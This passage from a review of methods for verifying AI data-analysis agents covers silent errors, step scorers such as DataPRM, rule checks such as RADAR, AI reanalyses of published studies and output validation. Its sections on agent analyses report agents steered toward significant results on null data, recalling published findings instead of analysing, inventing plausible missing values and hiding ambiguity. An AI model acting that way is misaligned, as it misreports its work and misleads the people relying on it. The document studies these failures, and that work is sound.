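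Error messages are also a poor guide to whether an analysis is correct. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs to answer 30 questions using data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. The model went through the questions three times, with up to three attempts at each program if it failed to run or printed its output in the wrong form. When the model was given the error messages before retrying, all 90 programs eventually ran and 69 gave the right answer. When it was given only the original request again, 87 ran and 69 gave the right answer. In both cases, more than a fifth of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer without any warning.

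### Five kinds of silent error

Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, audited the failures of DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that already reviews and revises its own plans. The agent scored zero on 580 of 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks: KramaBench (questions about large collections of mixed files), DA-Code (data-analysis programming) and DABStep (questions about a payments company's records). In 405 of those 580 runs (70%), it delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no problem.

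Yan and colleagues assign each silent error to one of five classes. The clinical example below comes from *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026), the missing-year example comes from the audit, and the last three are hypothetical.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope or selection | The analysis uses the wrong files, columns, rows or period | A study selects patients by date of visit instead of date of diagnosis |
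| Transformation | The analysis combines or reshapes the data wrongly | Joining two tables drops a year that only one of them contains |
| Calculation | The formula or statistic is wrong | An average per customer divides by the number of orders |
| Output | The result has the wrong form | The task asks for a percentage and the agent reports 0.12 |
| Unsupported data | The agent uses values that no source supports | The agent fills in a missing year with a plausible figure |

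These five classes are all errors in the analysis. Data can also be faulty, and some researchers plant faults in datasets to see whether agents notice.

A transformation error can produce a table that looks tidy. One task was to put two top-five rankings side by side, which should give a table with five rows. One baseline agent merged the two lists without stating which rows belonged together. In that case, a database pairs every row of one table with every row of the other, so the result had 5 × 5 = 25 rows. If the lists were the five most populous cities and the five wettest, the most populous city should appear only next to the wettest, but the merged table would also put it next to the other four. Twenty of the 25 rows are wrong because they pair unequal ranks.

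Each city appears five times in the table, so the row count and the column totals are five times too large. These are the only signs of the mistake. No cell is empty, every population and rainfall figure is correct, and the column averages are also correct because every city is repeated the same number of times.

Some errors fit more than one class. *AdaPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to sort voice clips into 12 spoken commands. A wrong file path made every test clip load as silence, and the agent labelled all 158,538 of them "unknown". This could count as a selection error or a transformation error. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long analyses, classifies errors differently, with a separate class for agents that had the right intention but wrote the wrong code. Joining the correct tables on the wrong column belongs in that class. The distinction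 is useful because a program can often test whether code matches a stated intention, but testing the intention itself is much harder.

The 70% figure needs some caution. Yan and colleagues were auditing a competitor of their own system, and they do not report who assigned the labels. They looked only at runs that scored zero, so the audit missed silent errors in runs that earned partial credit. The benchmark may also have caused some of the output errors. In the first version of the Eurostat test, Necula's instructions did not specify how programs should label rankings and units. Adding that information raised the score in the error-message condition by 23.4 percentage points, with the same model and questions.

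The survey *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) lists step scoring and rule-based checking as separate ways to verify an agent's analysis. Two systems from 2026, DataPRM and RADAR, illustrate these methods.

### DataPRM: scoring each step after querying the data

A process reward model scores every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) first tested three existing scorers on part of DABStep. An agent built on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, answered each question up to 16 times, and each scorer picked the attempt whose steps it rated highest. With ThinkPRM, one of the scorers, accuracy rose from 32.67% for one attempt to 40.00% for 16. But none of the three beat majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and ignores the steps.

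The scorers approved silent errors because they read the code and its messages without looking at the results. In one case, an agent was supposed to draw a 5.5-kilometre risk zone around proposed roads on a deforestation map. The code ran and reported that it had saved the map, and the scorer marked the step correct, but the zone was missing from the map.

The scorers also penalised harmless failures. An agent that opens an unfamiliar file often guesses a column name, gets an error, reads the real names and carries on. The scorers gave such steps low marks even in attempts that ended with the right answer, so they tended to discard good attempts.

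Some scorers became less accurate when they had more attempts to choose from. On the full benchmark, ReasonFlux-PRM's accuracy fell from 29.11% with four attempts to 23.56% with 16, while majority voting's rose from 34.66% to 38.00%. A larger pool contains more right answers but also more wrong ones that the scorer rates highly.

Qiu and colleagues therefore trained DataPRM, a small model with 4 billion parameters that can investigate before it gives a score. For each step, it receives the task, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, and the new step's code and output. It then writes code of its own, runs it on the data and reads the result, and it can repeat this until it is ready to decide. It can also put questions about an image or a manual to other models. Finally, it gives a reason and one of three scores:

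- 1 for a correct step
- 0.5 for a mistake the agent can recover from, such as a wrong column name
- 0 for a fatal error.

By contrast, one part of the training reward in *VeriGraph* is the share of steps that execute successfully, so a step that runs but gives a wrong result scores as well on that part as a correct one.

The middle score matters when the step scores are averaged to rate a whole attempt. Suppose one step in a four-step attempt uses a wrong column name, which the agent then corrects. The average is (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.875, while an attempt with one fatal step averages 0.75. A scorer that gave 0 for every mistake would rate them equally. Averaging can still favour the wrong attempt when there are many steps. Over ten steps, one fatal error gives an average of 0.9, while three corrected mistakes give 0.85. The attempt with the fatal error therefore scores higher unless DataPRM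 also marks down the later steps that depend on that error.

In DataPRM, a model still decides the score after seeing what the code returns, so DataPRM is not strictly a check. It learned to score from more than 7,000 examples labelled by another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2. In a sample of 100, those labels agreed with human judgments 86% of the time.

Qiu and colleagues tested it on DABStep and on 78 data-analysis tasks from ScienceAgentBench, which are based on scientific research. These are the numbers of tasks solved when each method chose among 16 attempts:

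| Method | ScienceAgentBench (78 tasks) | DABStep (450 tasks) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a mathematics scorer | 16 (20.51%) | 131 (29.11%) |
| Majority voting | 18 (23.08%) | 171 (38.00%) |
| Qwen3-235B scoring its own steps | 19 (24.36%) | 179 (39.77%) |
| DataPRM | 20 (25.64%) | 184 (40.89%) |

The paper's headline gains, 7.21% on ScienceAgentBench and 11.28% on DABStep, are larger than its gains over majority voting. DataPRM solved only two more tasks than majority voting on one benchmark, which could easily be luck, and 13 more on the other. The more convincing result is that DataPRM did at least as well as a model 58 times its size.

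Some of the gain came from running code. With four attempts per DABStep question, a version that only read the steps solved 152 tasks, one that could run code over several rounds solved 165, and adding the 0.5 score raised that to 167. With 16 attempts, the totals were 175, 179 and 184, so running code helped less and the 0.5 score helped more. DataPRM used about three times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as GenPRM, a scorer that only reads.

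Step scores also helped in training. Qiu and colleagues trained a coding model with 7 billion parameters, basing half of its reward on the final answer and half on DataPRM's average step score. The outcome score replaced DataPRM's score for the last step when the two disagreed. The trained model scored 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, two sets of questions about data, and outperformed the same model trained on final answers alone. The model trained on final answers alone gave less varied responses over time, and its reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps.

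The model learns nothing from attempts with tied scores, which may explain part of the benefit. When all four of its attempts at a question fail, a mostly sound one can still get a higher step score. However, DataPRM's own mistakes have the most influence on those questions.

DataPRM did badly in an outside test. Naik and colleagues used it to supervise an agent while the agent worked on past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. The agent made five attempts at each competition, and the best one counted. The table gives its average percentile on the competition leaderboards, where higher is better:

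| Supervisor | 38 easier competitions | 54 harder competitions |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| DataPRM | 54.6 | 23.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading only | 63.0 | 31.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, running checks | 69.0 | 36.1 |

The agent did worse with DataPRM than with no supervisor. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Qiu and colleagues had left prediction tasks out of DataPRM's scope, and Claude Sonnet is a much more capable model that also worked from a list of common failings, which it could extend for each competition. But the result points to a limit of scoring steps one at a time, since an agent that settles for the first model that works may make no mistake in any single step.

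Running checks did better than reading in both sets of competitions, although the difference was statistically significant only in the easier set. In the voice-clip case, the supervisor noticed that every clip had the same predicted probabilities, confirmed that the code was building paths to files that did not exist, and told the agent how to fix it.

### RADAR: testing declared operations against the data

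Yan and colleagues' system, RADAR, uses a language model to interpret the task and fixed rules to look for conflicts with the data. It first surveys the files and records their columns, some of their values and how much of each file it has inspected. It then selects the material relevant to the question and gives it to the agent, with the location of each item.

The agent must submit every operation in a fixed form, as one of eight types that include loading a table, inspecting a column, running a query and submitting an answer. For a query, it must supply the code in SQL (the standard database language), the names of the input tables and a name for the result. Before running the query, RADAR checks it against each rule that can handle that kind of query and has the observations it needs. If a rule finds a conflict, RADAR rejects the query and returns a description of the conflict, the relevant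 observations and suggested revisions.

In the ranking task, RADAR had recorded five rows in each table, and the agent's query gave no condition for pairing the rows. RADAR rejected the query and required either a condition or an explicit statement that the agent wanted every combination. The agent then paired the rows by rank.

RADAR's rule for filters is more cautious. Suppose a query keeps only the rows where the country is "United States", but the table uses "USA". No row matches, so a count of American customers comes out as zero, which may look like a genuine answer. A preview of the first few rows cannot show that "United States" is missing from the column, because it might occur further down. RADAR therefore rejects a filter value only if it is absent from a complete listing of the column's values.

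RADAR treats its list of a column's values as complete if 0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d, where d is the number of distinct non-empty values in the column, τ is the largest number of values RADAR will list, and L is the list it obtained. The second condition means that L has exactly d entries and no repeats. If d is 2 and L contains "USA" and "Canada", the list is complete and RADAR rejects "United States". If d is 40 and L has ten entries, the list is incomplete and the query goes ahead.

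This makes false rejects unlikely but allows some false accepts. If a column contains both "USA" and "United States", a filter on either one passes but misses the rows with the other spelling. The filter rule also covers only exact matches in text columns, and an agent can filter in Python, where the SQL rules do not apply.

Some suspicious results appear only after a query has run. If a filter or join returns no rows, RADAR inspects the values involved and reports what it finds. It leaves the decision to the agent because an empty result can be correct.

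With the same underlying model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RADAR made 289 silent errors on the 1,054 tasks, compared with DS-STAR's 405. It also failed to deliver a result on only 24 tasks, compared with 84. Among the results that the agents did deliver, the share with silent errors fell from 41.8% to 28.1%:

| Class of silent error | DS-STAR (970 deliveries) | RADAR (1,030 deliveries) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |
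| Transformation | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Calculation, output and unsupported data | 11.8% | 8.8% |
| All silent errors | 41.8% | 28.1% |

Transformation errors fell from about 120 to 38, which accounts for roughly 82 of the 116 errors that disappeared. One would expect the rules to work best on these errors, because a step such as merging two rankings without a pairing condition is almost always wrong, whatever the question.

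The rules account for only part of the improvement. Silent errors rose from 289 to 377 when Yan and colleagues switched off the rules, the feedback and the automatic repairs, and from 289 to 409 when they kept all three but withheld the material from the initial survey. The second figure is about the same as DS-STAR's total. Giving the agent the right material at the start seems to have prevented more errors than checking its operations afterwards.

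RADAR improved the overall score on all three benchmarks, most of all on DABStep's hard questions, where accuracy rose from 22.8% to 47.1%. On the 72 easy questions, accuracy fell from 86.1% to 80.6%, a difference of four questions. RADAR's DABStep result is good but not exceptional, since another system, in *Data Agents* (2026), reached 50.79% on the hard questions and 94.44% on the easy ones.

DABStep's 450 questions are also repetitive. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) found that they take only 113 distinct forms, 12 of which cover half the benchmark. It also recovered 59 of the hard answers from public sources. These findings also weaken the evidence for DataPRM, whose clearest gain over majority voting was on DABStep.

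### Why scope errors barely fell

Scope errors fell only from 17.6% to 15.6% of deliveries, or from about 171 to 161, and remained the most common class. RADAR can detect when an operation conflicts with the data, but most scope errors are operations that don't match the question. For example, a table of patients may have complete columns for both visit dates and diagnosis dates. A query that uses either column runs properly and returns a sensible number of patients, but nothing in the table shows which group the person asking had in mind.

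Checks on simulation models have the same limit. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), testing whether a model built and ran caught none of 30 silent errors. Checks on the model's behaviour flagged 16 but missed the cases where the agent had misread the specification.

Better documentation prevents some scope errors. Official statistics use short codes for populations, units and measures, and an agent that guesses their meaning can select the wrong rows. Without an explanation of the codes, 39 of the 90 programs in Necula's study used the wrong filters. With a description of the dataset's codes and units, four did, and the share of fully correct answers rose from 27.8% to 51.1%. DABStep's hard questions also need documentation. They require little advanced SQL, but some of the rules for calculating fees are in a written manual, so a competent query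 based on the tables alone runs without an error and returns a wrong number.

Documentation does not help if the question is ambiguous. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 prediction tasks. In one, the original instructions asked the agent to predict the number of bicycles rented, in a column called "count". The researchers renamed that column "val_1", added a decoy called "val_2" with the same distribution of values, and asked the agent to predict "value". Five AI models chose the wrong column in 39% to 63% of their runs, where guessing would give about 50%. The agents' failure was choosing without telling anyone, as they flagged the ambiguity in at most 4% of their final answers.

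When the agents could ask one question before starting, they used the wrong column in only 2% to 24% of runs, and their scores regained much of what they had lost. These results are a best case because every answer was truthful and immediate. The tasks were also designed to be impossible to resolve from the files alone, so the error rates do not measure how often real requests are this unclear.

Agents are also bad at knowing when to ask. When instructions encouraged questions, they often asked about tasks that were clear, and most of Claude Haiku 4.5's unnecessary questions in the prediction tasks were about style. When instructions discouraged questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in 94% of the ambiguous tasks with renamed columns and in none of the clear ones. But under the same instructions, GPT-5.4 never asked in a second set of tasks, where the missing information was how the predictions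 would be scored. No combination of model and instructions worked well on both sets.

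## Analysing the data afresh and testing the analysts' choices

A reanalysis tests a claim on the original data with new code, so it can expose errors that rerunning the original code would repeat. But a claim stated in words can usually be tested in more than one way. To test whether people who sleep less earn less, an analyst has to decide how to measure sleep, whether to include part-time workers and what else to adjust for. If the new result differs from the published one, one of the analysts may have made an error, or both may have made reasonable but different choices.

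### A language model reanalyses 180 studies

For *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues at LMU Munich had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse 180 published studies, mostly from psychology, economics and political science. The studies came from SCORE, a large programme that tests published claims in these fields. For each study, the model received a claim in plain language, a dataset and the full paper, but not the original code. It had to commit to one analysis, run it, and submit a test statistic and a conclusion (the same as the original study's, inconclusive or opposite). It repeated this process to give five analyses per study, each in a fresh workspace. The model could often see the original statistic in the paper, but its instructions forbade copying it.

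The researchers converted each statistic to Cohen's d, which measures an effect in standard deviations. For two groups of equal size, d = 2t/√df, so the earlier example of t(28) = 2.20 gives a d of 0.83. The researchers then averaged the five values for each study and counted the effect as recovered if the average was within 0.05 of the published d. In the example, this narrow margin requires t to lie between 2.07 and 2.33, and leaving out one of the 30 participants could easily move it outside that range.

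Eleven studies produced no usable effect size. In the other 169, the model reached the published conclusion 80% of the time and recovered the effect size 24% of the time, or 50% if a margin of 0.20 is allowed. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, a model with downloadable weights, did slightly better on effect sizes (34% and 31%) and about the same on conclusions.

For 82 of the studies, Holtdirk and colleagues could also compare the model with people, using the project described earlier in which at least five analysts tested each claim:

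| Agreement with the published study | Model | Human analysts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |
| Effect size within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |

The human figures differ from the 74% and 34% that the project reported because this table counts studies instead of individual reanalyses. For effect sizes, that means averaging the analysts' estimates for each study and comparing the average with the published value. If four analysts get the published value of 0.30 and a fifth gets 0.60, four out of five reanalyses match, but the average is 0.36, so the study does not count as a match.

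The model did much worse on the remaining 87 studies. The overall rates imply that it recovered fewer than one in ten of their effect sizes and about two-thirds of their conclusions. Most of the 82 studies came with the original data, whereas some of the others had only data from a later replication, which collects new observations. According to *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026), only half of SCORE's well-powered replications reproduced the original significant result, and the effects were typically much smaller. Even a perfect analysis of replication data would therefore often miss the published effect size.

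### Why the model agreed with the papers

The 95% doesn't show that the model is a better judge than the human analysts. Every claim in the sample was a published effect in a stated direction, so a judge that always answered "same conclusion" would have scored 100%, and the study can't show how often the model would accept a false claim. There is some evidence that the model wasn't simply agreeing with what it was told to expect. It agreed with 82% of the papers when told to expect the claim to hold up, and still agreed with 77% when told to be sceptical.

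The advantage on effect sizes amounts to about ten studies and disappears with the wider margin. It may also come from anchoring on the paper, since the model was instructed to follow the methods section, while the human analysts were free to pursue any defensible analysis. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the published effects but only 0.11 with the averages of the human reanalyses. If the model had simply been better at finding what was in the data, one might expect it to agree more with the human analysts.

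Holtdirk and colleagues tested whether the model was anchoring on the paper's text by withholding parts of it. The model still recovered 24% of the effect sizes without the methods section, and 22% with only the abstract. The first result proves little, because the model still had the results section and its tables. The abstract-only result is better evidence, since abstracts seldom include the test statistic. The researchers suggest that the claim and the structure of the dataset guide the model's choices. That could also be a form of anchoring, because an archived dataset may already contain the variables the original authors constructed and leave out the people they excluded.

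The model might also have remembered the studies, which appeared between 2009 and 2018. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu report in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) that some agents in pilot runs recalled the published findings of a well-known dataset instead of analysing it. Holtdirk and colleagues asked Claude about the papers without giving it the data. It reported knowing 14 of the 180, and none of the effect sizes it recalled came within 0.20 of the published value. They also found no sign of copying in the model's recorded reasoning. However, the question told the model not to guess, so this check may have missed weaker memories. The researchers also accept that earlier exposure could have helped the model write suitable code even if it couldn't recall a number.

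The most likely explanation is that the model usually did compute its results and tended to choose a conventional analysis much like the authors' own. That would make it useful for finding claims that don't follow from their data, but much less useful for testing whether another reasonable analysis gives a different result. Holtdirk and colleagues recommend it as a first screening, with experts making the final judgment.

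### Reproducing cancer statistics

The benchmark SEER-Repro, from *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, consists of 20 papers that all use SEER, the cancer registry of the US National Cancer Institute. An agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol received each paper, 39 tables of data and the relevant manuals, and wrote code to reproduce the findings. The researchers split the findings into 2,190 atomic claims, such as a mean age at diagnosis of 63. A number counted as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published one, and as "close" if it was within 10%.

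The agent reproduced 1,694 claims (77.4%) and came close on another 76. The rate for individual papers ranged from 53.3% to 99.5%. The remaining 420 claims failed for these reasons:

| Cause | Claims | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Data unavailable (212) or apparently revised since publication (39) | 251 | 59.8% |
| Mistake by the agent | 48 | 11.4% |
| Paper and documentation do not specify the analysis | 47 | 11.2% |
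| Original software unavailable, so the agent approximated it | 28 | 6.7% |
| Cause unknown | 26 | 6.2% |
| Suspected mistake in extracting or grading the claim | 20 | 4.8% |

A language model drafted these diagnoses and the researchers reviewed them. Many of the data problems come from changes to the registry. For example, it dropped Detroit from its standard releases in 2022, so nobody can rebuild some older groups of patients from the current files. No category covers mistakes in the papers themselves, and any that exist are probably among the 26 unexplained failures. So the 77.4% reflects the survival of the data more than the quality of the research.

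### Changing one choice at a time

The second stage of SEER-Repro tested whether the findings depended on the authors' analytical choices. It covered only the 579 findings (of 901) whose atomic claims the agent had all reproduced, because a test of this kind needs a working baseline. The procedure has five steps:

1. An agent lists up to 20 choices behind a paper's findings.
2. It proposes defensible alternatives to each.
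3. It runs the original analysis again to confirm the baseline.
4. It changes one choice, leaves everything else alone and reruns the analysis.
5. A model scores the effect on the paper's conclusions from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means a major qualification, a loss of support or a reversal.

Four language models ran this procedure, and two coding agents looked for consequential choices using their own methods. Together they flagged 55 of the 579 findings (9.5%), of which only 14 were flagged by more than one analyst. The researchers think this shows that different models notice different problems, but false alarms would produce the same pattern.

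One of the researchers, who has medical expertise, examined ten high-scoring cases and upheld none outright. In seven, the alternative only slightly qualified the paper's conclusions. In two others, it was probably worse than the original choice. In one of these two, the paper had found no significant improvement in bone-cancer mortality since the 1990s. The agent selected patients by the site of the tumour instead of by the registry's "Bones and Joints" category, which added 3,974 records and made the improvement significant. But the added records changed the mix of diseases being studied.

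The reviewer left the tenth case open. A paper had attributed a rise in melanoma of the head and neck mainly to tumours in the nasal cavity, after testing the nasal and non-nasal trends separately. The agent compared the two trends directly and found no significant difference (p = .46). The paper's claim may be too strong, but the data are noisy, and a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the trends are equal.

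This is a small review by someone who worked on the project, so it doesn't give a reliable false-alarm rate. In the bone-cancer case, the calculation showed that the definition of the disease changed the result, but it couldn't settle which definition was better. The reviewer had to consult the registry's manuals to judge that.

### Changing several choices together

Varying one choice at a time cannot detect a result that fails only when two or more choices change together. Suppose an analysis involves five choices with 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2 options. Changing them one at a time requires ten alternative analyses, while a multiverse analysis runs all 192 combinations (4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2).

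Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, used AI agents to reanalyse 324 papers. Each paper studies a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some firms or investors but not others, such as a change in the rules for trading certain stocks. The agents reproduced 42% of the main estimates. They then varied the four to eight most consequential choices in each paper, which typically gave 192 combinations. To limit cherry-picking, one agent fixed the options and the method for calculating p-values before any agent estimated an alternative.

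On average, 68% of a paper's combinations of analysis choices gave an effect in the published direction, but only 25% did so with p below .10. In 16% of the papers, changing a single choice took the claim from holding in at least half of the combinations to holding in no more than a tenth. The most influential choice was most often how to define the outcome.

The results also show that changing only one choice at a time can understate how much a claim depends on the analysts' choices. Among the claims the agents had reproduced, the paper's own combination of choices supported the claim in 81% of cases. With one choice changed, an average of 64% of combinations supported the claim, and with three or more changed, an average of 47% did.

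The finance findings look far more fragile than the cancer findings, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Many of the cancer claims are counts, rates and trends from one registry, whereas the finance claims are estimates of cause and effect. The criteria also differ, since a finance claim loses support once its p-value exceeds .10, while a cancer finding was flagged only for a major change. The finance agents also had the authors' own data for only eight papers and rebuilt the data for the rest from databases, so the reconstructions may explain some of the fragility.

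Not every combination of analysis choices should count equally against a claim. Gao and Xiao point out that a true effect can lose significance under options that add noise or change what the analysis estimates, and they don't expect a credible study's result to hold up under every alternative.

### Disagreement among human and AI analysts

Researchers learned how large this problem is by giving many people the same data. In one project, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. In another, 73 teams studied whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, and their estimates varied widely. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, the teams' expertise did not explain the variation in projects like these.

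Such projects take months or years, but AI agents can imitate them in hours. Bertran and colleagues collected 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the one on referees. They told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate, but the agents still disagreed about its size and sometimes its direction. Describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible changed the conclusions only modestly. But when the instructions encouraged agents to search for supporting results, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, than when the instructions called the hypothesis implausible.

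A second model audited the full record of every analysis and rejected a third of them. It rejected more than half of those from agents told to seek support, compared with just over a fifth of the others. Rejecting these analyses narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not close it.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave each agent a short statement of belief, for or against immigration, for example, and told it to analyse the data rigorously. They didn't ask for any particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. The two sides got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and the choice of which model to report widened the gap. On the immigration data, the difference between the two sides was 72% as large as the difference between human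 teams with opposing views.

Most of these analyses passed review. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and a panel of three trained statisticians, deciding by majority, passed 31 of a sample of 40 (78%). The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis, as a journal's readers would, but not the 99 models the agent had discarded. The statisticians often disagreed with each other, so a pass from this panel is fairly weak evidence that an analysis is sound.

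*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reports that newer models may be harder to steer with stated beliefs, but that they still select for significant results. Four recent agents received simulated data in which every true effect was zero and were asked for a compelling, defensible finding. Depending on the agent, between 54% and 98% of their reports contained a p-value below .05, compared with about 5% expected from an analysis chosen in advance.

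### Measuring selection

A judge can estimate how unusual a reported result is among those that other analyses would have given. Miao and colleagues measure this with what they call the m-value. They collect many analyses of the same data, find the share with a result at least as high as the reported one and the share with a result at least as low, and double the smaller share.

The reference set for the immigration question contained 4,392 analyses that had passed the AI review. One human team had reported a strongly negative effect with an m-value of .03, meaning that about 66 of the 4,392 analyses gave a result at least as negative (2 × 66/4,392 = .03). If the human reports had been typical of the set, about 5% would have had m-values below .05, but 13.5% did.

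The m-value depends on which analyses are in the set. Suppose someone added 1,000 analyses by agents with extreme anti-immigration views, and 100 of them were at least as negative as that team's. The m-value would rise to 2 × 166/5,392 = .06, although neither the data nor the team's analysis had changed. Gunsilius and colleagues raise this objection, which Miao and colleagues acknowledge. They add that an unusual result may still be well supported, because the m-value doesn't measure the evidence against a result's own null hypothesis.

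Their alternative keeps the instructions fixed and varies the data. It uses the fact that a judge can run an AI agent again from the beginning, which is impossible with a human analyst. The judge draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the agent's final analysis on each. Some subsamples give a p-value at least as small as the reported one and the rest give a larger one. The judge then lets a fresh agent analyse each subsample and records how often it chooses the same analysis. If u is the reported p-value, a is the share of agents that choose the analysis when its result looks favourable, and b is the share that choose it otherwise, the corrected p-value is

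ua / (ua + (1 − u)b).

Suppose an agent reports p = .03, and fresh agents choose the same analysis on 50% of the favourable subsamples and 10% of the others. The corrected p-value is .015/(.015 + .097), or about .13, so the result is no longer significant. If the agents choose the analysis equally often in both groups, the p-value stays at .03. In simulated trials with no real effects, the correction cut the rate of false findings from nearly 100% to 5.1%.

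The method works only if the agent chooses the same analysis often enough to count. In 19 of 99 simulated cases, no fresh agent chose it, so there was no estimate. The method also assumes that the person giving the instructions didn't revise them after seeing results.

### Choosing between defensible analyses

A corrected p-value helps the judge decide how much to trust a result given how an agent selected it, but not whether the analysis answers the right question. In the immigration data, the most important choice was how to measure immigration. Some analyses used stocks (the number of immigrants already living in a country) and others used flows (the number arriving). Using stocks cut the odds of a positive estimate to about a ninth, while using flows multiplied them by about five. Agents with pro-immigration views were more likely to use flows.

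Either measure fits the question the analysts received, which was whether immigration affects public support for welfare. That support might respond to how many immigrants people live among (the stock) or to how quickly the number is growing. Of the 4,392 analyses, 71% gave a negative estimate, but this doesn't show which measure to use, because the share depends partly on how often the agents happened to choose stocks. Someone has to specify whether the claim is about the number of immigrants or its growth.

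## Validating structured outputs and tracing each number to its source

A report can be wrong even when the analysis behind it is sound, because someone copying results into tables and sentences can drop a unit, put a value in the wrong column or use a result from another run. Validation checks whether every field in an output is present, has the right unit and lies in a plausible range. A provenance check compares each reported number with the file it should have come from.

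### Schemas, units and ranges

A schema describes, in machine-readable form, what an output must contain. For a medical study, it might require a field called "mean_age" that holds a number between 0 and 120, and one called "sex" that holds one of a few listed words. JSON Schema (2020) is a standard language for writing such rules. A program called a validator rejects any output that lacks a required field, has text where a number belongs, or has a number outside the allowed range. The validator doesn't compare values with the study's data, so it accepts a mean age of 36 even if the data give 63.

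Language models now produce output that fits the schema almost every time, so a valid output is weak evidence that its values are correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from articles, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, met the schema 99.3% of the time but got only 79.8% of the values exactly right. The highest score on any kind of source was 83.0%, for articles, while the best for meeting transcripts was 23.7%. Some of these errors are harmless, because the scoring rejects "United States" when the reference answer is "American" and penalises a correct list in a different order. But human reviewers also find many errors. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset for training models to fill in schemas, a model's draft answers all fitted their schemas,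 but annotators who reviewed 100 of them changed 272 of 858 values.

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a unit error. As *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026) recounts, ground software produced figures in pound-force seconds, but the navigation system expected newton-seconds. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, the laboratory's director stressed that nobody had recognised and corrected such a simple error. The simulation code in *From Code to Figure* (2026) guards against such errors by attaching a unit to every quantity, so the compiler rejects any line that adds a length to a time before the program can run.

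That doesn't help if a person enters the wrong unit. Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, found a coating in their own laboratory's records listed as 319.4 metres thick, presumably instead of 319.4 nanometres. Their notebook software now tests whether a measurement's stated uncertainty lies between a thousandth of the value and the value itself. This entry would pass, because its uncertainty was 15.3 and the limits are 0.3194 and 319.4. Both numbers were in the same wrong unit, so their ratio looked normal. To catch the error, the software needs a limit on the thickness itself, such as one millimetre.

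Range limits can also catch mistakes that leave the unit unchanged. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads values off published graphs. One graph showed the square of a coupling, a pure number that measures how strongly particles interact, but the system needed the coupling itself. When the model and the conversion program both took the square root, or neither did, the results were off by about eight orders of magnitude. A unit check can't detect this, since the square of a pure number is also a pure number. The developers told the model to return the plotted values unconverted and had the program test whether they were plausible for a squared coupling. The error for that paper fell to 0.04 orders of magnitude, or about 10%.

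### What written rules catch in a data table

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, compared validation rules with a language model's reading of the same tables. The study used CrossAudit, which runs checks on a piece of work and also has a model read it. That model must come from a different company than the model that produced the work.

Dong drew 280 tables of 120 rows from four physical-science datasets on subjects such as the strength of concrete. Each table came with a card that gave the meaning and unit of every column. Half were clean, and the other half each had one of seven planted faults, with 20 tables per fault. A validator based on the cards tested for values out of range, impossible negative values, duplicate rows, placeholder codes such as −999, and measurements rounded to whole numbers. The model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each table four times, and a serious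 objection in any reading counted as a flag.

| | Validator | Model | Either |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faulty tables flagged (of 140) | 92 | 65 | 112 |
| Clean tables flagged (of 140) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The model's four flags on clean tables were all requests for fuller column descriptions. Two of the 112 faulty tables were also flagged only because of such a request, so the two methods together found a real fault in 110. The validator's perfect record on clean tables slightly overstates its accuracy, because Dong had already removed duplicate and impossible rows from the source data.

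The validator caught all 80 tables with a fault that one of its rules described. It caught only 12 of the 40 with mixed units or swapped columns, because those faults break a rule only if they push a value outside its limits. The model identified the fault in 18 of the 28 it missed. In one table, the radii of three atoms had a range of 135 picometres but an average of only 1.6. This is impossible because the largest radius must be at least 135, which makes the average at least 45. The planted fault had converted only the average to ångströms.

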